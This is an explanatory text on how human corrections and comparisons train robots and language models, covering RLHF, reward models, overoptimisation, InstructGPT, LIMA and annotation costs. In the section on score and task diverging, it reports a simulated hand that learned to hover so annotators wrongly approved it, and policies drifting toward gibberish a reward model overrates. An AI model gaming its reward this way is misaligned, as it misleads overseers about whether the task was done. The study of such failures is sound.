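To work out which of the 10,000 commands helped, the team trained a second model, called a value function, to predict from the scene how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 3,000 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 2,900. The robot has got 100 steps closer in only 50 steps, so those actions score +50. If the second prediction is still 3,000, they score −50. Roughly the best 40% of the robot's actions are tagged "good" and the rest "bad". Human corrections are always tagged "good", whatever the value function predicts. The policy learns from all of these actions, with the tag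 as part of its input, and in use it always receives the "good" tag.

The paper counts attempts rather than hours, so the last column below estimates how long operators spent on the attempts with corrections, assuming each ran to the time limit used in the tests.

| Task | Time limit | Unaided attempts | Attempts with corrections | Operator hours (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 600 | 0 | 0 |
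| Fold any of 11 kinds of laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | 40 |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | 24 |
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 s | 1,200 | 720 | 120 |

That makes about 184 hours, or around 1% of the time that went into the pretraining demonstrations. It leaves out the people who judged the attempts and put the shirts and cups back after each one. (An appendix also describes the unaided box attempts as demonstrations, which would add up to 200 hours of human work.)

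Compared with the same model after demonstrations alone, this effort more than doubled how many espressos the robot made and how many varied laundry items it folded successfully per hour. The failure rate fell by about half. Success rates passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which the team tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes for a chocolate factory. Box output fell after the first round of practice and doubled after the second.

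It's hard to say how much of the gain came from the corrections. The espresso and box runs used both corrections and practice, and the paper reports no espresso run without corrections. In T-shirt folding, successful folds per hour rose by 50% without corrections, but that policy was already reliable and mostly needed to get faster. In another test, the robot succeeded 97% of the time at folding a shirt with the collar facing up. The main text presents this as learning without interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it, so this test doesn't show how much the corrections helped.

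### Noticing in time and knowing what to do

Amin and colleagues found that as the robot approached its operators' own speed at folding T-shirts, it became hard for them to step in and do better, so they ran out of useful corrections. An operator can save a shirt that is about to slide off the table, but can't easily show the robot how to make a good fold two seconds faster.

Timing is also difficult on slower tasks. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle. The mistake only becomes clear later, when the portafilter won't fit into the machine. An operator who takes over at that point usefully shows the robot how to recover from a bad grip, but the robot still doesn't learn to pick up the portafilter properly.

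A late correction can also make the reward misleading. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating every step of a successful attempt alike. If the robot makes a mistake and a person steps in to make the attempt succeed, these methods credit the mistake along with the steps that fixed it.

Corrections also vary in quality. Taking over a moving robot is disruptive, and Amin and colleagues concede that even experts can't do it equally well each time. Their method nevertheless tags every correction "good" automatically, on the assumption that it is right. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, keeps that assumption. *ROVE* (2026) drops it, arguing that humanoids are so complicated to steer that corrections are bound to be uneven. It cites work on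 robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the hand jump and the robot perform worse afterwards.

Part of a correction can be good while the rest is noise. Someone guiding a plug into a socket may carefully control its sideways position but pay little attention to how fast it goes in. *BEE* (2026) describes a model that learns how people correct a given movement and how consistent they are in each direction. It keeps the robot close to the correction only in the directions where people are consistent. With the same amount of robot data, this method succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods. It also needed the fewest interventions on all three real-robot tasks.

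Hu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, changed the instructions to the operators instead. By default, operators mostly push the task forward from wherever the robot got stuck. Under the new rules, they had to move the robot back to a familiar position first, then complete the current part of the task, and then end the attempt. The backward move doesn't advance the task, but it teaches the robot to try again. If a robot succeeds at half its attempts and can always reset itself, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding within three tries, assuming the tries are independent.

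With five hours of data, the team's robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier project had reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but it used a different robot in a different laboratory, so the comparison is loose. On the team's own robot, the method needed at most half as much data as demonstrations did, and it also outperformed ordinary human-gated DAgger. This is a large reduction in data for a change in instructions, and it suggests that the range of situations the corrections cover matters more than the number of hours spent correcting.

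### Hands on the controls, eyes on the robot

Several teams have measured how often people intervene. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), one trained operator, who didn't know which method was being tested, supervised every run. The operator controlled the robot for about 15–20% of steps early in training and 0–3% near the end.

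These figures understate the work. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a supervisor monitors the robot throughout training, takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets stuck or seems likely to fail, and rearranges the objects by hand after every attempt. A supervisor who steers for 2% of the steps still has to watch the rest. Hu and colleagues left attempts that succeeded without help out of their data budget, although an operator had to be ready to step in during those too.

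Programs have begun to take over the job of watching the robot. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to detect when the robot has stopped making progress and to steer it back to a more promising position. This cut human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also learns which kind of help to use and when to hand control back. It averaged 89.67% success on five real tasks, with people in control only 0.77% of the time. On one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its unaided success rate rose from zero to 88%.

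Reusing operators' corrections can also save their time. The espresso, laundry and box policies were separate specialists, each trained with its own corrections and practice. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single general model, trained on the specialists' recorded experience with notes on the speed and quality of each attempt, matched their success rates and sometimes worked faster. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced that outside developers could fine-tune its latest models on data from their own robots.

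With the general model, a person can sometimes correct the robot by talking to it. The robot made a few false starts and didn't finish when it was asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Nobody had to steer its arms, but the coach had to watch and know what the next step should be. After several coaching sessions, the company trained the part of the system that plans the steps on the person's instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a coach.

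## Teaching a simulated robot to backflip from human comparisons

An operator can correct a robot only by outperforming it, which nobody can do for some tasks. Hopper, a standard simulated robot, is a single jointed leg. Controlling its motors by hand to make it backflip would be nearly impossible, but anyone can see whether a backflip worked. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper using only people's ability to recognise a good attempt. People watched two short clips at a time and picked the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices, and RL trained the robot to score highly with the reward model.

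This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to train language assistants on the judgements of about forty contractors.

### Nine hundred choices

The robot started by moving at random. A program cut clips of one to two seconds from its attempts and showed them in pairs to an annotator, who chose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The reward model trained on the choices so far and rewarded the robot at every moment as it practised. Practice, comparison and reward-model training ran at the same time, so the annotator kept seeing new behaviour as the robot improved.

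With a reward model, the annotator watches only a small part of the robot's practice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time, while the annotator made about 900 choices in less than an hour. Each choice compared two 1.5-second clips, so the annotator saw 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of the practice. At one bit per choice, the reward model learned what a backflip is from 900 bits, or about 110 bytes. The researchers also took two hours to write a reward formula for a backflip by hand. The formula worked, but they thought the flip looked a lot less elegant.

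The researchers themselves judged the clips for the backflip and two other new behaviours. They also hired contractors to teach standard tasks that already had a reward formula or a game score. They hid that score from the system (on Atari games, by blacking out that part of the screen) but could use it afterwards to check the result.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: repeated backflips | 900 | Flipped consistently and landed upright |
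| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner: move forward on one leg | 800 | Learned it in under an hour of human time |
| Enduro, a driving game: stay level with other cars | about 1,300 | Stayed level much of the time, but changes of background confused it |
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched RL with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Matched or beat RL with the true score on some games, fell short on others |

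Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the standard tasks each needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labour cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing about 25 dollars. They concluded that cutting the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as labour.

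The contractors made mistakes. On most Atari games, their comparisons were often about as useful as 40% fewer error-free ones, which the team generated from the true score. By that measure, 5,500 human comparisons were about as useful as 3,300 error-free ones. In Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

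But training on human comparisons sometimes worked better than training on the game's own score. Overtaking in Enduro is hard to discover by trial and error, and the game gives no credit for getting close. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, so the policy could learn from their comparisons before it first passed one. Such comparisons avoid a weakness of yes-or-no rewards, which don't help a model that never succeeds.

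### From choices to scores

RL requires a numerical reward, but a human comparison only gives a choice between two clips. The reward model turns these choices into numbers using the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each clip gets a score, and the difference between two clips' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other, just as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

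Suppose each clip has some positive strength, and that its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Writing the strength as *e* to the power of a score *r* keeps it positive whatever the score. The probability that an annotator prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

which is the softmax function from the dog photograph, with two categories instead of three. If the annotators' choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of these probabilities. Training looks for the scores that make this product as large as possible. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the loss:

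$$\text{loss} = -\sum \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

For example, if the reward model gives two clips scores of 2 and 1, it predicts that the annotator will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. If the annotator does prefer the first, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two scores are −0.27 and +0.27, so subtracting them from the scores would give 2.27 and 0.73 and raise the predicted preference to 82%. If the annotator picks the second clip instead, the loss is 1.31 and the slopes are +0.73 and −0.73, so this less expected choice changes the scores almost three times as much.

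In the robot experiments, each clip had 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task, and its score was the sum of the rewards for those steps. Choosing between two clips adjusted the reward for every step in both, so the annotator never had to identify the moment that made one clip better. Over many comparisons, steps that often appeared in preferred clips received higher rewards.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also predict a 73% preference, and Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. The scores can therefore rank two answers to a question, but they don't measure whether either is good.

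The gap between two clips' scores depends on how often people agree. If annotators prefer one kind of clip to another 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1. If they always prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap would grow without limit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. As with image labels, random mistakes only narrow the gaps between scores, while a shared bias, such as a liking for flattery, can change their order.

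### When the score and the task come apart

In one experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover in front of it, so that from the camera's angle it appeared to be holding the object. The annotators approved these clips because they couldn't judge depth on a flat screen. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene as a guide to depth. The limit was people's ability to judge what they saw, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the reward model's error.

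The reward model can be wrong even when every human choice is right. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens if annotators compare clips only at the start of training, when the policy is still clumsy. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played the same rally over and over. The reward model had learned only part of what the score rewards from the early clips. The solution is similar to the one DAgger uses for the same problem with demonstrations, which is to keep asking people about the situations the current policy gets into.

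Developers of language models often collect the comparisons first and train afterwards, so they need another safeguard. The usual one is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Training maximises

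$$\text{average reward} - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of response *y* and π(*y*) is the new one. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the new model favours responses that the original rarely gave. The number β sets the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution. Adding a sliver of probability to response *y* raises the average reward at a rate of *r*(*y*) and the penalty at a rate of β(ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every response, because otherwise shifting probability from one response to another would improve the total. So *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) equals some constant, and rearranging gives

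$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales.

A hypothetical model has three possible responses. It gives A, an adequate answer worth 1, about 90% of the time, and B, a good answer worth 2, about 10% of the time. C is worthless gibberish that the model produces once in a million attempts, but the reward model, which was never trained on anything like it, mistakenly scores it 10.

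| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score from the reward model | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 10.9% | 0.0002% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 76.3% | 23.0% | 0.7% | 1.29 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 97.6% | 9.79 | 0.04 |

With β at 1, the policy gives the good answer more than twice as often and almost never produces the gibberish. Halving β squares each multiplier, so the multiplier for C goes from about 22,000 to 485 million, and the policy produces mostly gibberish. The reward model's average score is higher than ever while the true quality has collapsed, which is called overoptimisation.

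Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking real quality throughout training would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and tracked the score the gold model gave the policy's responses. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

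The researchers also tried best-of-*n* sampling, a simpler method than RL that generates *n* responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If *d* is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gold score followed *d*(*a* − *b d*) for best-of-*n* and *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*) for RL, where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and further optimisation makes the answers worse. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

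For a given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the divergence penalty, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Rafailov and colleagues removed the need for a separate reward model. Rearranging their formula for the best policy shows that the difference in reward between two responses equals β times the difference in ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)). Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss lets a developer train the language model directly on people's choices. This makes training simpler, but overoptimisation remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' RL formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score.

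### What more comparisons buy

More comparisons make the reward model more accurate, so training can move a policy further from its starting point before its true quality peaks. Gao and colleagues saw almost no benefit below about 2,000 comparisons, whatever the size of the reward model, and steady improvement above that. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times didn't help at all. They found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons.

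In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, improving a policy is like picking the best item from a pile of items whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of 10 random items is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. For a large pile of *n* items, the figure is close to √(2 ln *n*), so each tenfold increase adds less than the last.

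A dataset of *M* comparisons includes at most 2*M* different responses. The theory treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so the comparisons give no information about any response outside the dataset, and the policy can't do better than the best response inside it. A second limit comes from the divergence penalty. If the policy may move no further than a divergence of *K* from the original model, its average quality can rise by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. The smaller limit applies:

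$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality and *p* is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The paper also proves that, with well-chosen pairs and large budgets, a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of this limit. So the gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller.

Unless *K* is the limit, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles the logarithm and raises the gain by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. If *K* is the limit, extra comparisons don't help until the developer also lets the policy move further. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising *K* in step with log *M*, since a larger *K* than the data can support risks overoptimisation.

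To test the formula, they had a reward model with 70 billion parameters judge up to 300,000 pairs of chatbot responses. They then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these judgments, and found the best gold score that best-of-*n* sampling could reach with each model on new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line. The curve had the same shape when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed, but it fitted slightly less closely.

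A curve based on log *M*, without the square root, fitted the smallest model about as well, at 99.0%. For the two larger models, the curve with the square root had a statistically significant advantage. The fitted curves also include a free constant, so they don't directly confirm the factor of 1.4. Still, every curve that fits is nearly flat at the right-hand end, so a developer who already has 300,000 comparisons of this kind would gain little from another 300,000.

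### Choosing what to compare

That conclusion depends on how the developer collects the comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2026) compares two main ways of training Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. In the offline version, the original model wrote all the responses, and training began only after a judge had made all the choices between them. In the online version, the latest version of the model wrote responses to 64 prompts at a time, and both it and the reward model changed after every batch. With all its refinements, the online version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline version with 200,000, measured by how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

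The first of the algorithm's three innovations is the "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to the RL signal for both responses in a pair. To get that signal, the reward model predicts the probability that a response would beat the other, and the algorithm subtracts one half. If the better response has a 73% chance of winning, its signal is +0.23 and the worse one's is −0.23. A nudge of 0.02 would change these to +0.25 and −0.21. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, but with the nudge the collapse didn't happen. The paper doesn't fully explain why. One possibility is that pushing down a bad answer raises all the others, including worse ones, just as lowering "cat" raised "fox" as well as "dog".

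The second innovation, an epistemic neural network, estimates how uncertain the reward model is. The team attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random numbers. All of them train on the same choices, so their predictions converge where those choices provide enough evidence and still differ elsewhere. The additions increased the parameter count by well under 5%.

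Information-directed exploration, the third algorithm, uses this disagreement to choose which responses the judge compares. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm sends the judge the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because choosing between them would give the reward model almost no information about the right answer. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

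Christiano and colleagues had already tried this idea in the work that taught a simulated robot to backflip. They trained three reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. A larger set of networks may measure uncertainty better, though this experiment and the later one differ in too many ways to be sure.

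Beyond the tenfold reduction they measured, Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold one, with a million online choices matching a billion offline ones. The experiments used 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each, so the projection extends the online curve about 5 times beyond the data and the offline curve about 5,000 times. It also assumes that the share of comparisons the trained model loses keeps shrinking as a power of the number of choices, *M*. Under Bradley–Terry, that roughly means the gain in reward is proportional to log *M*, while in Aouad and colleagues' formula it grows only as the square root of log *M*. The thousandfold figure depends on which curve is right, and the two are hard to tell apart up to 300,000 comparisons but would be far apart at a billion.

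The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about where comparisons come from. Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer fixes the pairs before learning anything about their quality, and leave adaptive collection to future work. Their theory also rules out learning about responses outside the dataset. In DeepMind's set-up, the reward model generalises to new responses and the policy improves, so the next batch compares better answers instead of drawing on the same set. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that relying on chance to produce good candidates is inefficient when good answers are rare, so the algorithm has to be designed to explore uncertain areas.

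Both papers used a model to simulate the human judge. DeepMind used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It picked winners at random with the probabilities given by Bradley–Terry, which guaranteed that the judge behaved as the algorithm assumes. Real annotators disagree with one another, get tired and find some comparisons confusing, so the saving with people could be smaller.

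A simulated judge also answers immediately. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and the model can't write the next responses until the last answers are in. If 64 annotators worked in parallel and took two minutes over each pair, the total wait would be more than ten hours. That is manageable for short chatbot answers, but if each comparison took an expert an hour, the wait would be 313 hours, or about two months of working days. Online collection needs far fewer judgements but makes training depend more on how quickly people can supply them.

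A different way of choosing pairs reduces the number of comparisons needed without updating the policy after every batch. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, predicted the quality of every answer, and picked two for a judge, also a language model, to compare. Fine-tuning on the selected pairs matched or beat fine-tuning on standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the comparisons. With the best selection methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset.

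Melikidze and colleagues found that picking the most uncertain pair, which is close to what DeepMind did, worked worse for fine-tuning than picking at random. It raised the average score on four benchmarks by 1.6 points, compared with 4.6 for random pairs and about 12 for the methods that picked answers with a large predicted gap in quality. This is probably because DeepMind used the comparisons to train a reward model, which benefits from comparisons whose outcome it is unsure of. Melikidze and colleagues instead fine-tuned directly on the pairs, using Rafailov and colleagues' method, so each pair had to contain a clearly better answer to learn from.

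The method with the largest fine-tuning gain, 13.7 points, needed no judgements. It always paired an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model in the same family and assumed that the large model's answer was better. Much of its lead came from a single benchmark, and reward models trained on its pairs did much worse than those trained on random pairs.

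## InstructGPT and the judgements of about forty contractors

GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, wrote fluent text but often failed to do what users asked. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story prompts. Web pages with one writing exercise often have several, so this was a plausible continuation, but it was no use to the user. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback, wrote the story.

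*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of training, each with its own prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | What contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
| RL | 31,144 | Nothing |

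Contractors wrote most of the prompts for the first stage themselves, because GPT-3's customers rarely sent it plain instructions. Once an early InstructGPT was online, most of the later prompts came from people trying it out. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

Ranking got more comparisons out of each contractor. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But the pairs overlap, since someone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. A full ranking of nine answers therefore carries at most 18.5 bits, not 36, and all the rankings together held at most 77 kilobytes of information about what the contractors liked. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate examples, the reward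 model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote 256,000 answers and the reward model scored them, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. This training alone made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. The team then mixed pretraining text into the updates, which recovered most of the lost performance.

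### Hiring people who agreed with the researchers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers had done the same flagging and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time and scored about 6 out of 7 on their written replies. They then wrote detailed instructions for the contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

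The instructions to contractors changed between training and testing. For training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. They left for later work the harder question of when a model should refuse.

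The contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had not supplied training data or taken a screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

The small model was better than the large one at answering the request, but it did not contain more knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

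### Why so little feedback was enough

The usual explanation is that the model had already gained its abilities in pretraining, and feedback only selected among them. This matches the formula for the best policy, which only reweights answers the original model could already give. An answer that the original model had almost no chance of giving will therefore usually stay rare.

Some of Ouyang and colleagues' results fit this well. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt made GPT-3 better at following instructions without any further training, and InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% against GPT-3 alone to 71% against GPT-3 with the examples. InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although at least 96% of its feedback data was in English and very little of it concerned code. The final training runs used less than 2% of the computing power used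 to pretrain GPT-3.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models won 30% and 27% of comparisons against the model fine-tuned only on the 12,725 demonstrations. Tasks in public collections tend to be ones that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted. Most customers wanted the model to write something or suggest ideas.

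In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of demonstrations should be enough. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or RL. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection.

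Crowd workers then compared the resulting model with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. It also beat a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 demonstrations from another project. In tests on a smaller model, training on better answers and more varied prompts helped, while adding more examples of the same kind made little difference.

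LIMA is good evidence that a thousand examples can turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. It is weaker evidence that comparisons and RL add little, because DaVinci003 started from a different pretrained model, and GPT-4 still beat LIMA most of the time. The figure of 1,000 also understates the human work. The answers from Stack Exchange had each earned a score of at least 10 from its users, so volunteers had already done much of the judging. LIMA's answers were also long, totalling roughly 680,000 tokens, compared with about 550,000 in all of InstructGPT's demonstrations.

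A thousand demonstrations can bring out more than style, though, provided they show the ability the developer wants. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on LIMA's examples, on 1,000 solved maths problems, and on 1,000 questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models trained on task-specific examples did far better on their own tasks than the model trained on LIMA's examples. This still fits the broader explanation, since a thousand solved problems are far too few to teach a model mathematics from nothing.

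### From demonstrations to a million comparisons

Meta's experience with Llama 2, an open chat model, shows why developers moved their budgets from demonstrations to comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the team got better results after setting aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources and using fewer, better ones from its own annotators. The team stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. The researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written. Annotators could still pick the better of two answers even when they could no longer write a better one than the model, so Meta put its effort into collecting comparisons.

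| Dataset | Comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 176,625 | Paid annotators |
| OpenAI, WebGPT (2021) | 13,333 | Paid annotators |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 200,000 to 1.2 million, from 33,207 rankings | About 40 contractors |
| Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness (2022) | 166,353 | Crowd workers |
| Stack Exchange (2023) | 1,038,480 | Users, by voting |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 | Paid annotators |

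If each of Meta's comparisons took two minutes, the whole set took about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or hardly better. They worked in weekly batches on answers from the latest models, to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed. The reward model's accuracy was still rising after more than a million comparisons.

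Meta also used the strength of each preference. It subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores before calculating the loss, with a larger margin for clearer choices. For example, a gap of 1 normally gives a loss of 0.31, but with a margin of 1 the loss is 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Anthropic had earlier discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data.

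More recent developers publish less. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected comparisons of answers about images. Annotators rated pairs on a seven-point scale and could correct mistakes in the winning answer, and a language model made extra losing answers by inserting errors into good ones. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent releases of human preference data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feedback used to train the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

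Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about 500,000 dollars and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers often throw out much of the early data and hope to see their model improve by week four or five.

### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The unscreened group agreed slightly more, at 77.3%. Expertise in the project didn't seem to help either, since the researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found agreement of 78% to 82%, but they used only 50 examples and gave half a point when one of the two people called a tie.

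An agreement rate of 72.6% could have quite different explanations. Every pair may have a better answer, which each contractor independently misses about 16% of the time. A perfect reward model would then match 84% of individual choices, and the majority vote of three contractors would be right 93% of the time. Alternatively, all contractors may agree on 45% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. In that case, no reward model could match more than about 73% of choices, and extra votes would not reveal a better answer in the pairs where contractors choose at random.

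OpenAI's reward model matched 72.4% of the contractors' choices, so it had either 11 percentage points left to gain or none. Meta's results suggest that many pairs are close to coin flips. On helpfulness, its reward model picked the winner 81% of the time when annotators called it significantly better, and 55% of the time when they saw hardly any difference. OpenAI couldn't check this for individual pairs because, to save money, it usually had only one contractor judge each.

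### Long answers and confident ones

Lambert lists several biases that annotators commonly share, including a liking for long answers, certain formatting and flattery.

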